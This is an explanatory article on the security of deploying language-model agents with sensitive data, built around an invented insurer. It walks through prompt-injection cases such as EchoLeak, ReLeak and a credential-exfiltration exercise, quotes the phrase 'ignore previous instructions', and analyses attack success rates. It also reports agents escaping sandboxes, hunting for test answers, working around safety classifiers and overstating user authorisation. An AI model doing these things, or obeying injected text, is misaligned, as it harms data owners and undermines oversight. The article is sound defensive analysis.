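# Deploying language models with sensitive data: isolation and limits on damage when safety policies are bypassed

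## What can go wrong when a model has access to sensitive data?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Organisations now connect these models to customer files, email, source code and internal systems so that they can answer questions about records and, if they can also send messages or edit documents, finish whole tasks. A model's safety policy is the set of rules about what it may reveal or do. The company that built the model trains it to refuse certain requests, and the organisation that deploys it adds written instructions, such as never to show one customer's details to another.

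A correctly configured database refuses every forbidden query, but a safety policy only makes a language model less likely to produce forbidden output. A bypass is any event in which the model acts against its safety policy, whether the cause is an attacker, a user or the model's own choice of method. An organisation can try to make bypasses rarer, and it can also arrange the surrounding systems so that a bypass does little damage.

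### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer holds 200,000 customer files containing bank details, medical reports and accident statements. Its 100 claims handlers each have 500 open cases and share an assistant, a language model that reads incoming email, searches the customer files, runs code on spreadsheets and sends replies. The assistant has instructions to discuss a claim only with the claimant and the handler in charge. To keep the installation simple, the insurer's engineers gave it a single account on the file store that can open every file.

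### How text becomes action

A model reads everything it works on as one sequence of text, called its context window. When a handler asks the insurer's assistant to answer a claimant, the context window holds the company's instructions, the handler's request, the claimant's email and perhaps some pages from the file. The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing in this process separates instructions from data. The article gives the example of software that scores job applicants. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may treat the line as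 an instruction. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection. It is indirect when, as here, it arrives in content that someone has asked the model to process.

In SQL injection, a similar weakness in older software, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Developers of language model systems can mark which parts of a prompt are data, or train the model to give instructions priority, and David C accepts that these techniques make attacks harder. But the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between instructions and data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

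Software selects much of the text in a context window. The insurer's 200,000 files would not fit, so a search program finds the passages that best match the handler's question and copies them in before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The handler may never see which passages the search picked. Anyone who can add a document to the searched collection may be able to get text into the window. If the collection is a mailbox, that includes anyone who can send it an email. Such text is untrusted content, meaning that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered it.

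By itself, a language model only produces text. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a code runner. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and details such as a recipient and a message. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, where the model reads it before continuing. A model that uses tools in a loop like this is called an agent.

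Tools make an injection more dangerous, because a sentence in an email can lead the model to send a message or delete a spreadsheet. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Tools also bring in more untrusted content. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector can pass every malware check and still load a project description in which an attacker has planted instructions for Claude, Anthropic's model.

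### Three causes of a bypass

A user can deliberately write input that gets a model to break its safety policy, which is called a jailbreak. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes one of the tricks, which exploited a common feature that emails customers a transcript of their chat. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address so that the request seemed to come from a genuine customer, then typed a simple instruction into the chat. The chatbot wrote what was in effect a phishing email and sent it from the company's address.

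A careless user can do as much harm as a malicious one. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher used an ordinary-looking email to trick an employee into running a prompt in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a system), encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic observed that a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch because the instruction came from the user, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

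An outside attacker cannot type into the chat, so they have to work through content that the model will read. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's mail and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a simple email was enough, and the attack exploited design flaws typical of assistants that use retrieval. On 3 December 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on the product. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls them "zero-click", meaning that the victim need not click anything. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, which the victim leaves unread. The next time the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot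 pulls the email into its context window and follows the instructions.

Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato knows of no customer harmed by them, so ReLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done. Criminals are trying something similar. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found real phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as bait for human readers. This finding doesn't show how often an assistant obeys the instructions.

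A model can also break its safety policy without an attacker or a bad request, by taking a route to its goal that nobody asked for. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, an enforced boundary around running code, to complete a task. It has also seen them search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In July 2026 the company disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test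 environment connected to the internet.

Better models may not eliminate this cause. Anthropic's engineers write that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected paths, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

These causes can combine, as they did when Anthropic's researcher wrote the malicious prompt and a colleague ran it. Distinguishing them is still useful because a defence against one may not stop another. A filter that scans incoming email for injections would not have stopped the coding assistant from searching for its configuration, and vetting the claims handlers does not protect against a malicious email from a stranger.

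### Disclosure, alteration and destruction

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) divides the possible harms into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. For stored data, these amount to disclosure, alteration and destruction, though a crash or lockout also denies people the use of data without destroying it.

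The insurer's assistant could disclose data by putting one claimant's medical report into a reply to another. Moving data to someone who is not entitled to it in this way is called exfiltration. Disclosure can also happen within the company, as when a handler asks about a neighbour's claim and gets an answer. Saltzer and Schroeder counted as disclosure any release against the wishes of whoever controls the information. They thought the biggest complication was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

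Code written by the assistant could alter information by overwriting the repair costs in a spreadsheet, or destroy it by deleting the spreadsheet. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that an intruder can alter information without ever seeing it, so an instruction in an email could still change the insurer's figures even if every leak were stopped. Alteration can also happen without an intruder. Anthropic's alignment researchers have published case studies of misbehaving agents, including one that altered records. Nobody can reliably retrieve a medical report once it has been disclosed, but a backup can repair alteration and destruction if somebody notices in time. A wrong number is much easier to overlook than a missing file.

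De Ceukelaire's phishing email does not fit this division well, because a stranger could have exploited the company's reputation without exposing or altering its records. A list of what can go wrong therefore has to include the actions a model can take as well as the data it can access.

### Blast radius, containment and model-level defence

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The second is the blast radius, the most harm that one bypass could do with the data, actions and credentials within reach. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the blast radius has grown along with the models' abilities and access. Giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service is now routine at the company, which would have rejected the idea a year earlier.

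The insurer's assistant has a large blast radius because its account can open 200,000 files and it can write to anyone. It also has what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) listed its three parts as access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The customer files, incoming email and outgoing replies supply one each, and the insurer bought the assistant to combine them.

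Model-level defences, such as training, instructions and classifiers (programs that flag suspicious inputs or outputs), make a bypass less likely. In tests they stop most attacks, but not all. Containment consists of limits enforced outside the model, which hold whatever the model outputs. If the insurer's mail server sends replies about a claim only to the claimant's registered address, no wording in an email can get the assistant to send them elsewhere. Containment also works without anyone having to guess the cause of the bypass. Anthropic gives the example of a credential that never enters the sandbox, so no user, attacker or inventive model can get it out.

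Restricting a model's access to data also makes it less useful. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary environment on the company's servers, with no access to the user's files. It can do very little damage there, but the engineers concede that it can also accomplish very little.

Human approval is an unreliable way around that trade-off. The model keeps its broad access and a person confirms each risky step, so the check sits outside the model but works only if that person reads the requests. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code and found that users approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew.

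### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege is a long-standing rule for limiting damage. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They cited the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example. The insurer violates the principle because the assistant's account can open 200,000 files, while a handler's whole caseload is 500.

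In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that access should depend on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything nobody has considered stays closed. They reasoned that a mistake in a system that grants permissions tends to block someone, who soon complains, while a mistake in a system of prohibitions tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal. An allowlist applies this principle by listing the permitted destinations or actions and refusing everything else.

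Excess privilege is dangerous even in a program that works as its programmers intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing information.

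A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's example is a compiler that a customer could trick into overwriting a billing file in the system directory SYSX. Hardy found fault with each obvious fix. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. Checking only for the billing file would have left other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The engineers added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

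Security engineers call the underlying fault ambient authority. The compiler only had to name a file and an operation, and the system checked the compiler's permissions but not the customer's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a token for the output file, and could not make it write to the billing file without a token for that file too.

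The insurer's assistant is in the compiler's position. Suppose an email contains an instruction to attach another policyholder's complete file. If the assistant complies, the file store receives a request from an account with permission to open every file, and it returns the file. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and considers them harder to fix than the classical kind. Tymshare's programmers could work out which of the compiler's writes served the customer and which served the company. A model chooses its requests by prediction from a context window that contains the attacker's sentence, so no programmer can guarantee that it will make the same distinction. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce it, for instance by attaching the handler's identity to every search and having the file store check the handler's permissions. The request for a stranger's file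 would then fail, but a request for any of the handler's own 500 cases would still succeed.

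## Why does a model that resists most attacks still leave a serious risk?

David C argued on 8 December 2025 that language models are "inherently confusable". The argument was a warning to security professionals who knew SQL injection well and thought prompt injection was the same problem, which would mean that a good engineering fix would eventually end it. If the argument is right, better models and filters will reduce prompt injection without ending it, and an organisation has to ask how much risk remains.

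### Why a complete fix may not exist

SQL injection could be fixed with parameterised queries because a database already handles commands and data differently. The engine executes commands, and it stores data or uses it in a query. David C also gives a hardware example, ARM's Memory Tagging Extension, which labels a processor's memory by purpose and enforces the separation.

A language model has no such difference to build on. The insurer's engineers can put a line above each claimant's email telling the assistant to treat what follows as data, but the model receives that line and the email as one sequence of tokens. The line makes the assistant less likely to follow instructions in the email, but nothing in how the model works prevents it from following them.

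Microsoft found that marking data in these ways makes injection harder. David C is more wary of filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in countless ways.

David C advises treating prompt injection as a residual risk that no product removes, and distrusting any vendor who promises to stop it. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

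The premises are sound, and they show that there is no guarantee without an enforced boundary, but they don't show how often a model will fail. They would all hold for a model that obeyed a planted instruction once in a billion emails, a risk the insurer could safely ignore. Human claims handlers have no enforced boundary in their heads either, and insurers still employ them. The size of the remaining risk therefore has to be measured.

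### How far success rates have fallen

One could reply to David C that training keeps making attacks less successful. Developers measure this with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. They publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

Models have improved quickly by this measure. VentureBeat used the May 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to compare models that operate a web browser. Without added safeguards, 50.7% of attack attempts succeeded against the older Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against the next model, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

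OpenAI's figures for its model GPT-5.6 Sol are also low, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers an August 2026 update. OpenAI used an automated attacker to generate direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and about 0.05% succeeded. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and other tool results succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The insurer's assistant is exposed to these hidden attacks because it reads strangers' emails all day. OpenAI has since reported that new training made GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks.

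*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts by outside researchers against Opus 4.8 and two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. All three models resisted most attacks, and fixed tricks for disguising a request hardly ever worked. Most of the successful attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises each attempt based on the last one.

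Progress hasn't been steady, however. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised Anthropic for disclosing this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. An organisation that upgrades to a more capable model therefore can't assume that the new model is also more resistant.

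### What one attempt means

Success rates from different tests are hard to compare because testers count different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains five prompt injection tests of one model. The safeguards in the last column are probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that can block the model's actions.

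| Test of Fable 5.1 | One attempt | Attempts that succeeded | At least one success | Attempts that succeeded with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | One run with an attack from a stored set of 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 attempts | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier attacker | One of 200 tries per scenario by a trained attacking program | 9.26% | 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% |
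| Coding, stronger attacker | The same, after longer and more varied training | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer | One of 200 tries per scenario by a program tuned to the test | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% |
| Browsing | One of 10 tries per scenario, using attacks first found on an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% |

The same model's attack success rate ranges from 0.07% to almost 57%, depending on the task and the attacker, so a buyer who is quoted a rate of 0.1% knows the result for only one row of this table.

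The benchmark in the first row comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests to attack AI models. Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios involving harms such as data theft and destruction. Because each version uses a fixed set of attacks, the benchmark measures how well a model resists attacks that people have already devised. The set also changes between versions. The Decoder gives 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, while the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, gives 4.8% for the same model.

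The coding tests used Shade, an attacking program also from Gray Swan, which had learned from practice on earlier Claude models. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 had not become weaker, so the first figure was low partly because the first attacker was not very good. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) had already shown that stronger, adaptive attacks could get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

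Anthropic regards the stronger test as a stress test rather than a forecast. The attacking program practised on the same scenarios used to score it and had 200 tries at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its system, and they risk being detected with each attempt. This argument is reasonable for a system built for one company, such as the insurer's assistant, but weaker for a product sold to thousands of companies, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private before sending anything to a victim.

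The Fable 5.1 result also includes answers from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs separate classifiers that look for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests and can send a request to the older model. In the stronger coding test, they sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. It may be very resistant, or it may have faced easier attacks, because the classifiers determined which requests reached it. Customers get the two models combined, so the relevant figures for them are 56.87% without probes and 12.80% with them.

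### How small chances add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, they all fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n.

Suppose 1,000 hostile emails reach the insurer's assistant in a year and it has a 99.9% chance of resisting each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 1 - 0.999^1000, or 63%. A model ten times as resistant would lower that chance to 9.5%, but it would return to 63% if attackers sent ten times as many emails.

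Actual attack success rates are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than this formula gives. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts in another Gray Swan benchmark, and around 5–6% of the time when allowed 100 adaptive attempts. The formula gives 9.5% for 100 attempts at 0.1%. Rounding could explain the whole gap, since a true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1% and gives 5.8%.

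For the older Opus 4.6, the gap between the measured results and those expected from independent attempts is too large to be explained by rounding. VentureBeat reports that when this model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 79% by the eighth attempt and be close to 100% long before the 200th. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

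The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 95 of 100 scenarios are impossible to break and each of the other five breaks on 2% of attempts, the average success rate is 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, an attacker will probably have broken four or five, and further attempts can't raise the total above five. The formula overestimates the number of broken scenarios because it assumes every scenario has the average success rate.

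Learning has the opposite effect. An adaptive attacker's fiftieth attempt draws on 49 failures, so it may be more likely to succeed than the first. In that case, the formula will predict too few breaks. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger for a particular deployment.

The insurer's calculation changes again because hostile emails are often copies of each other. If all 1,000 carry the same text, they will tend to fail or succeed together. The chance of any success in a year could then be far below 63%, but hundreds could succeed in a bad year. Anthropic similarly says that when an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes, a working attack compromises every agent that summarises it. Whether or not the emails are copies, the average is one success a year, and a calculation of expected loss would use that average.

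An attacker may also get several attempts from one email. If the insurer's software saves a hostile letter in a claim file, the assistant may read it again whenever a handler asks about that claim. Anthropic warns that an injection can get into an agent's stored memory or working files, and the agent then reloads it each time it starts.

Safety is also hard to demonstrate by testing. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 1% with 1,000 independent hostile emails, the insurer would need an attack success rate of about one in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, if n independent trials produce no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The insurer would therefore need about 300,000 attempts without a success to support its target. In the browser test of Fable 5.1 with safeguards, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. This excellent result is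 still compatible with a true rate of 0.27%, at which 1,000 emails would have about a 93% chance of including at least one success.

These percentages measure how often attacks succeed in tests, not how likely a breach is. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's results, which count successes in OpenAI's test environments. Most real attackers are less skilled than Gray Swan's contestants, and a successful injection does little harm if the model can't reach anything valuable. The rates are most useful for comparing models on the same test and for checking whether a plan depends on the model never failing.

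### What model-level defence is good for

Improving the model is still worth the effort. In the insurer's calculation, a tenfold reduction in the attack success rate made a successful attack within a year unlikely rather than probable. A lower success rate also forces attackers to make more attempts, which can be logged. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal its early stages.

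Model-level defence also covers harms that limits outside the model can't easily prevent. A mail server can check that a reply goes to the right claimant, but it can't check whether the reply wrongly promises to pay the claim. Anthropic accepts that where limits on the environment aren't available, the model and its classifiers have to compensate.

Several such defences together are better than one, though perhaps by less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% only if their failures are independent. An attack worded like a routine request may get past both for the same reason.

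Attackers can also get past a good layer by trying repeatedly. In the stronger coding test, the probes cut the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. With 200 tries at each scenario, the attacking program still succeeded in all 40 scenarios.

Safeguards sometimes interfere with each other too. Anthropic introduced its cybersecurity classifier to stop people misusing a powerful model, but the classifier passed coding requests to an older model. This made Fable 5.1 look worse than Opus 5 against the earlier attacking program, which succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% of the time against Opus 5. The company says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

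### Bypasses that look like ordinary work

All these tests rely on an attack differing from what the user wants in some way that a model or a classifier could notice. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an employee ran the malicious prompt as their own request, which removed that difference. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

That is a success rate of 96%, whereas Anthropic's published rates for injections are often below 1%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because running one prompt 25 times measures how reliably it works once somebody has pasted it in. It doesn't measure how many employees would fall for the email. But the result exposes an assumption behind the low rates. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user wants.

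Afterward, Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive piece of text to the conversation that would help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

A more suspicious model might have defeated this prompt by refusing to send credentials anywhere, whoever asked. But engineers sometimes need to move credentials between systems, so the refusal would also block legitimate work. It would also be only a tendency of the model, which a differently worded prompt might overcome. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, through a network rule that blocks the upload whatever the reason and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of Claude's reach.

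The insurer faces a simpler version of the problem when a claimant writes to say that she has changed her email address and asks for her accident report to be sent to the new one. A fraudster who knows her claim number could send the same words. A classifier that is given only the text must either allow both requests or block both, and more training won't help because the text is identical. The insurer needs to check the request another way, such as by calling the phone number it already has on file.

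Better detection can catch attacks that differ from permitted work somewhere in the detector's input. Engineers can improve it by adding information to that input, such as who owns the destination address, but it still can't identify a bypass that matches permitted work in all the information it receives.

Bypasses that come from the model's own choice of method can be just as hard to spot, because the model is trying to do the job. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. It found cases where the model, trying to finish the user's task, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but a rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 cases in every million outputs.

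An attack success rate does not count this behaviour, because no attacker is involved. Developers look for it in separate alignment tests, which also have limits. A September 2026 revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

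## How is the blast radius of a deployment worked out?

The blast radius depends on permissions, network rules and stored passwords. Engineers can list these before the model handles any email, even though nobody can test the model in every setting it will meet. David C's advice to imagine the attacker using the tools directly is a good way to begin, because it doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour. The insurer's engineers should picture a stranger using the assistant's file search, mail program and code runner, because an attacker who bypasses the safety policies could do anything that stranger could.

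### Listing what the model can reach

The list starts with the data the model can read, which is everything its account can open, not only what its users usually ask for. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked six systems in which a language model answers questions by querying databases. The insurer's assistant has one of the weaknesses they describe, a shared account with broader rights than the person asking. They also point out that several permitted queries can together reveal something that none reveals alone. If the insurer let its assistant give out only average payouts, someone could still ask for the average on a street of ten houses, then for the average without number 12, and work out what that household received.

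Next, the engineers should list the actions the model can take. For each tool, they should write down the widest use it permits, which may be much wider than its purpose. They built the mail tool for replying to claimants, but it can send any attachment to any address.

Credentials are harder to list because one often leads to another. *SoK* (2025) describes a method that draws permissions as a graph, with an arrow from each account to whatever it opens, and counts everything reachable along the arrows. A mailbox leads to more accounts than most people expect. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an email that tells an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages to an attacker and then delete them. An attacker with access to a handler's mail could get into any account that resets its password by email, including accounts unrelated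 to the file store.

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, give a way to score such chains. Their paper concerns ordinary networked services, but a stolen key opens the same doors whether a person or a language model gave it away. For each credential x, they take p(x), the chance that someone compromises it in a chosen period, and multiply it by W(x), the combined weight of all the services that it opens directly or indirectly. A service has a larger weight if losing it would do more harm. The score for the whole system is the sum over all credentials:

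blast radius score = Σ p(x) × W(x).

If three credentials open the same service, the sum counts that service three times, so it can overestimate the expected harm but never underestimate it. The sum is accurate enough when compromises are rare. If each credential has an independent 1% chance of compromise, the sum gives a 3% chance of losing the service, and the exact chance is 2.97%. At 50% each, the sum gives an impossible 150%, while the exact chance is 87.5%.

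Agents can also hand work and permissions to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each agent in such a chain a scope and a damage budget, and proves that no agent can reach more than the one before it, provided that each agent hands on no more than it has. An attacker who takes over the fourth agent gets only what that agent has left. The budget is only as accurate as the scores for how much damage each resource could do, which a company has to derive from its own risk records.

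The engineers then list who can receive the model's output. The insurer's assistant can email anyone. Willison notes that data can also leave through a web request, an image loaded from another site or a link the user clicks.

The last entry is how long access lasts. Taipale and Lainio calculate their probabilities over a fixed period, such as the time until a company replaces a key or detects its theft. If nobody changes the password to the insurer's file store, a thief can take the 200,000 files and then come back every week for the new claims.

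### Expected exposure

From this list the insurer can estimate how many files it should expect to expose in a year:

expected exposure = attempts × attack success rate × files reachable.

If the insurer receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, 0.1% of the attacks succeed, and the shared account can reach 200,000 files, the expected number of file exposures is 1,000 × 0.001 × 200,000, or 200,000 a year. The insurer could reduce this by buying a better model, or by having the file store check each search against the permissions of the handler or of the single case in hand.

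| Design | Attack success rate | Files reachable in one success | Expected file exposures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | 0.1% | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Shared account, model ten times as resistant | 0.01% | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Access to one handler's cases | 0.1% | 500 | 500 |
| Access to one case | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |

Limiting access to the handler's cases reduces the expected exposure 400-fold with no change to the model. It is also the more dependable improvement, because the insurer can count the files an account can open but is much less certain of the success rate, which varied widely between Anthropic's tests of a single model. If the true rate were 10%, one-case access would expose 100 files a year, and the shared account would expose every file 100 times.

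The number of attempts is uncertain too, and the insurer doesn't control it. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, cites a Google study that found prompt injections in public web pages. Some were harmless pranks, but malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The same rise in hostile email would raise every figure in the last column by 32%.

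The formula assumes that each successful injection exposes everything within reach. Its figures are too high if a handler notices the injection after only one file has got out, and too low if the attacker finds a credential that opens another system.

It also counts a file again each time it is exposed. Two successful attempts against the shared account count as 400,000 exposures, although the insurer has only 200,000 files. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63%, so the expected number of different files exposed is about 126,000. Repeats make little difference with handler-level access. If the same emails were spread evenly over 100 handlers, they would expose about 498 different files on average.

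Independence doesn't affect the average number of exposures, but it does affect how the losses are distributed between good years and bad ones.

### Rare total losses

Under the formula's assumptions, the insurer with the shared account and the more resistant model will lose either no files or all 200,000 in any given year, never the average of 20,000. If attempts are independent, about 90% of years will pass without a loss. A manager who budgets for 20,000 exposures a year will set aside too much in most years and far too little in a year with a breach.

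With handler-level access and the weaker model, the insurer would suffer a successful attack in 63% of years, but each success would expose at most 500 files. In the worst case, a single email sent to all 100 handlers would work on every one of them. It could expose all 50,000 open cases, but the 150,000 files in nobody's current caseload would not be exposed. An insurer might reasonably prefer this to the better model with the shared account, even though incidents would be more common. To choose, it needs to compare the worst single event as well as the average. Taipale and Lainio also treat the worst single compromise as a separate check on a design.

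### Harms that aren't files

Counting files treats a file about a cracked windscreen the same as one containing a psychiatric report. Weights like Taipale and Lainio's can correct for this, though somebody has to choose them. Other harms can't sensibly be measured in files. If a prompt injection changes the bank details on one claim, it affects one file, but the loss is whatever the insurer pays into the wrong account.

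Wang and colleagues divide an attacker's goals into hijacking an agent, misleading it and draining its resources. Besides blast radius, they measure the error in the agent's answers and the growth in its resource use. In one example of misleading an agent, an attacker plants a file that says to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent has no rule for choosing between this file and the database's own description of the figures, so it reports inflated revenue, although no data has leaked. To drain resources, an attacker can insert a few badly distributed values into a column that the database uses to match tables. This can make a query use many times more computing resources and slow the system for other users. For harms like these, the insurer's list of actions is more informative than its count of files.

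### The lethal trifecta

A full inventory takes time and has to be updated as tools change. A quicker check for data theft is to see whether the deployment has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If any one of them is missing, the theft fails, however easily the model is fooled.

In June 2025 Willison listed 14 cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, of this kind of attack affecting products including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's iOS app. The vendors fixed nearly all of these promptly, usually by closing the route data could leave by.

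But vendors can't do this for combinations that users put together themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and two tools that are harmless on their own can together complete the trifecta. Sometimes a single tool can complete it. Researchers found that GitHub's official connector could read public issues (problem reports that a stranger can file), read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which can leak the private code.

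Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta*, he calls even 99% a failing grade because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Such a filter makes a loss less likely but doesn't reduce its size. Willison recommends removing one of the trifecta's three parts, and he finds that external communication is generally the easiest to remove.

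*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns this advice into a rule that software can apply. In the paper's example company, an agent that can read the database may not also send external email or make web requests. If an agent's task seems to require both, a filter removes its permission to communicate externally. The paper calls an agent with all three parts "unconditionally exploitable", which is too strong because good models now resist most injections, but the rule doesn't depend on that claim. Under this rule, the insurer's assistant would be unable to answer a claimant if it could read the customer files.

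McKerchar writes that people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on it, and that pilot projects fail when engineers constrain an agent so much that it is no longer useful.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

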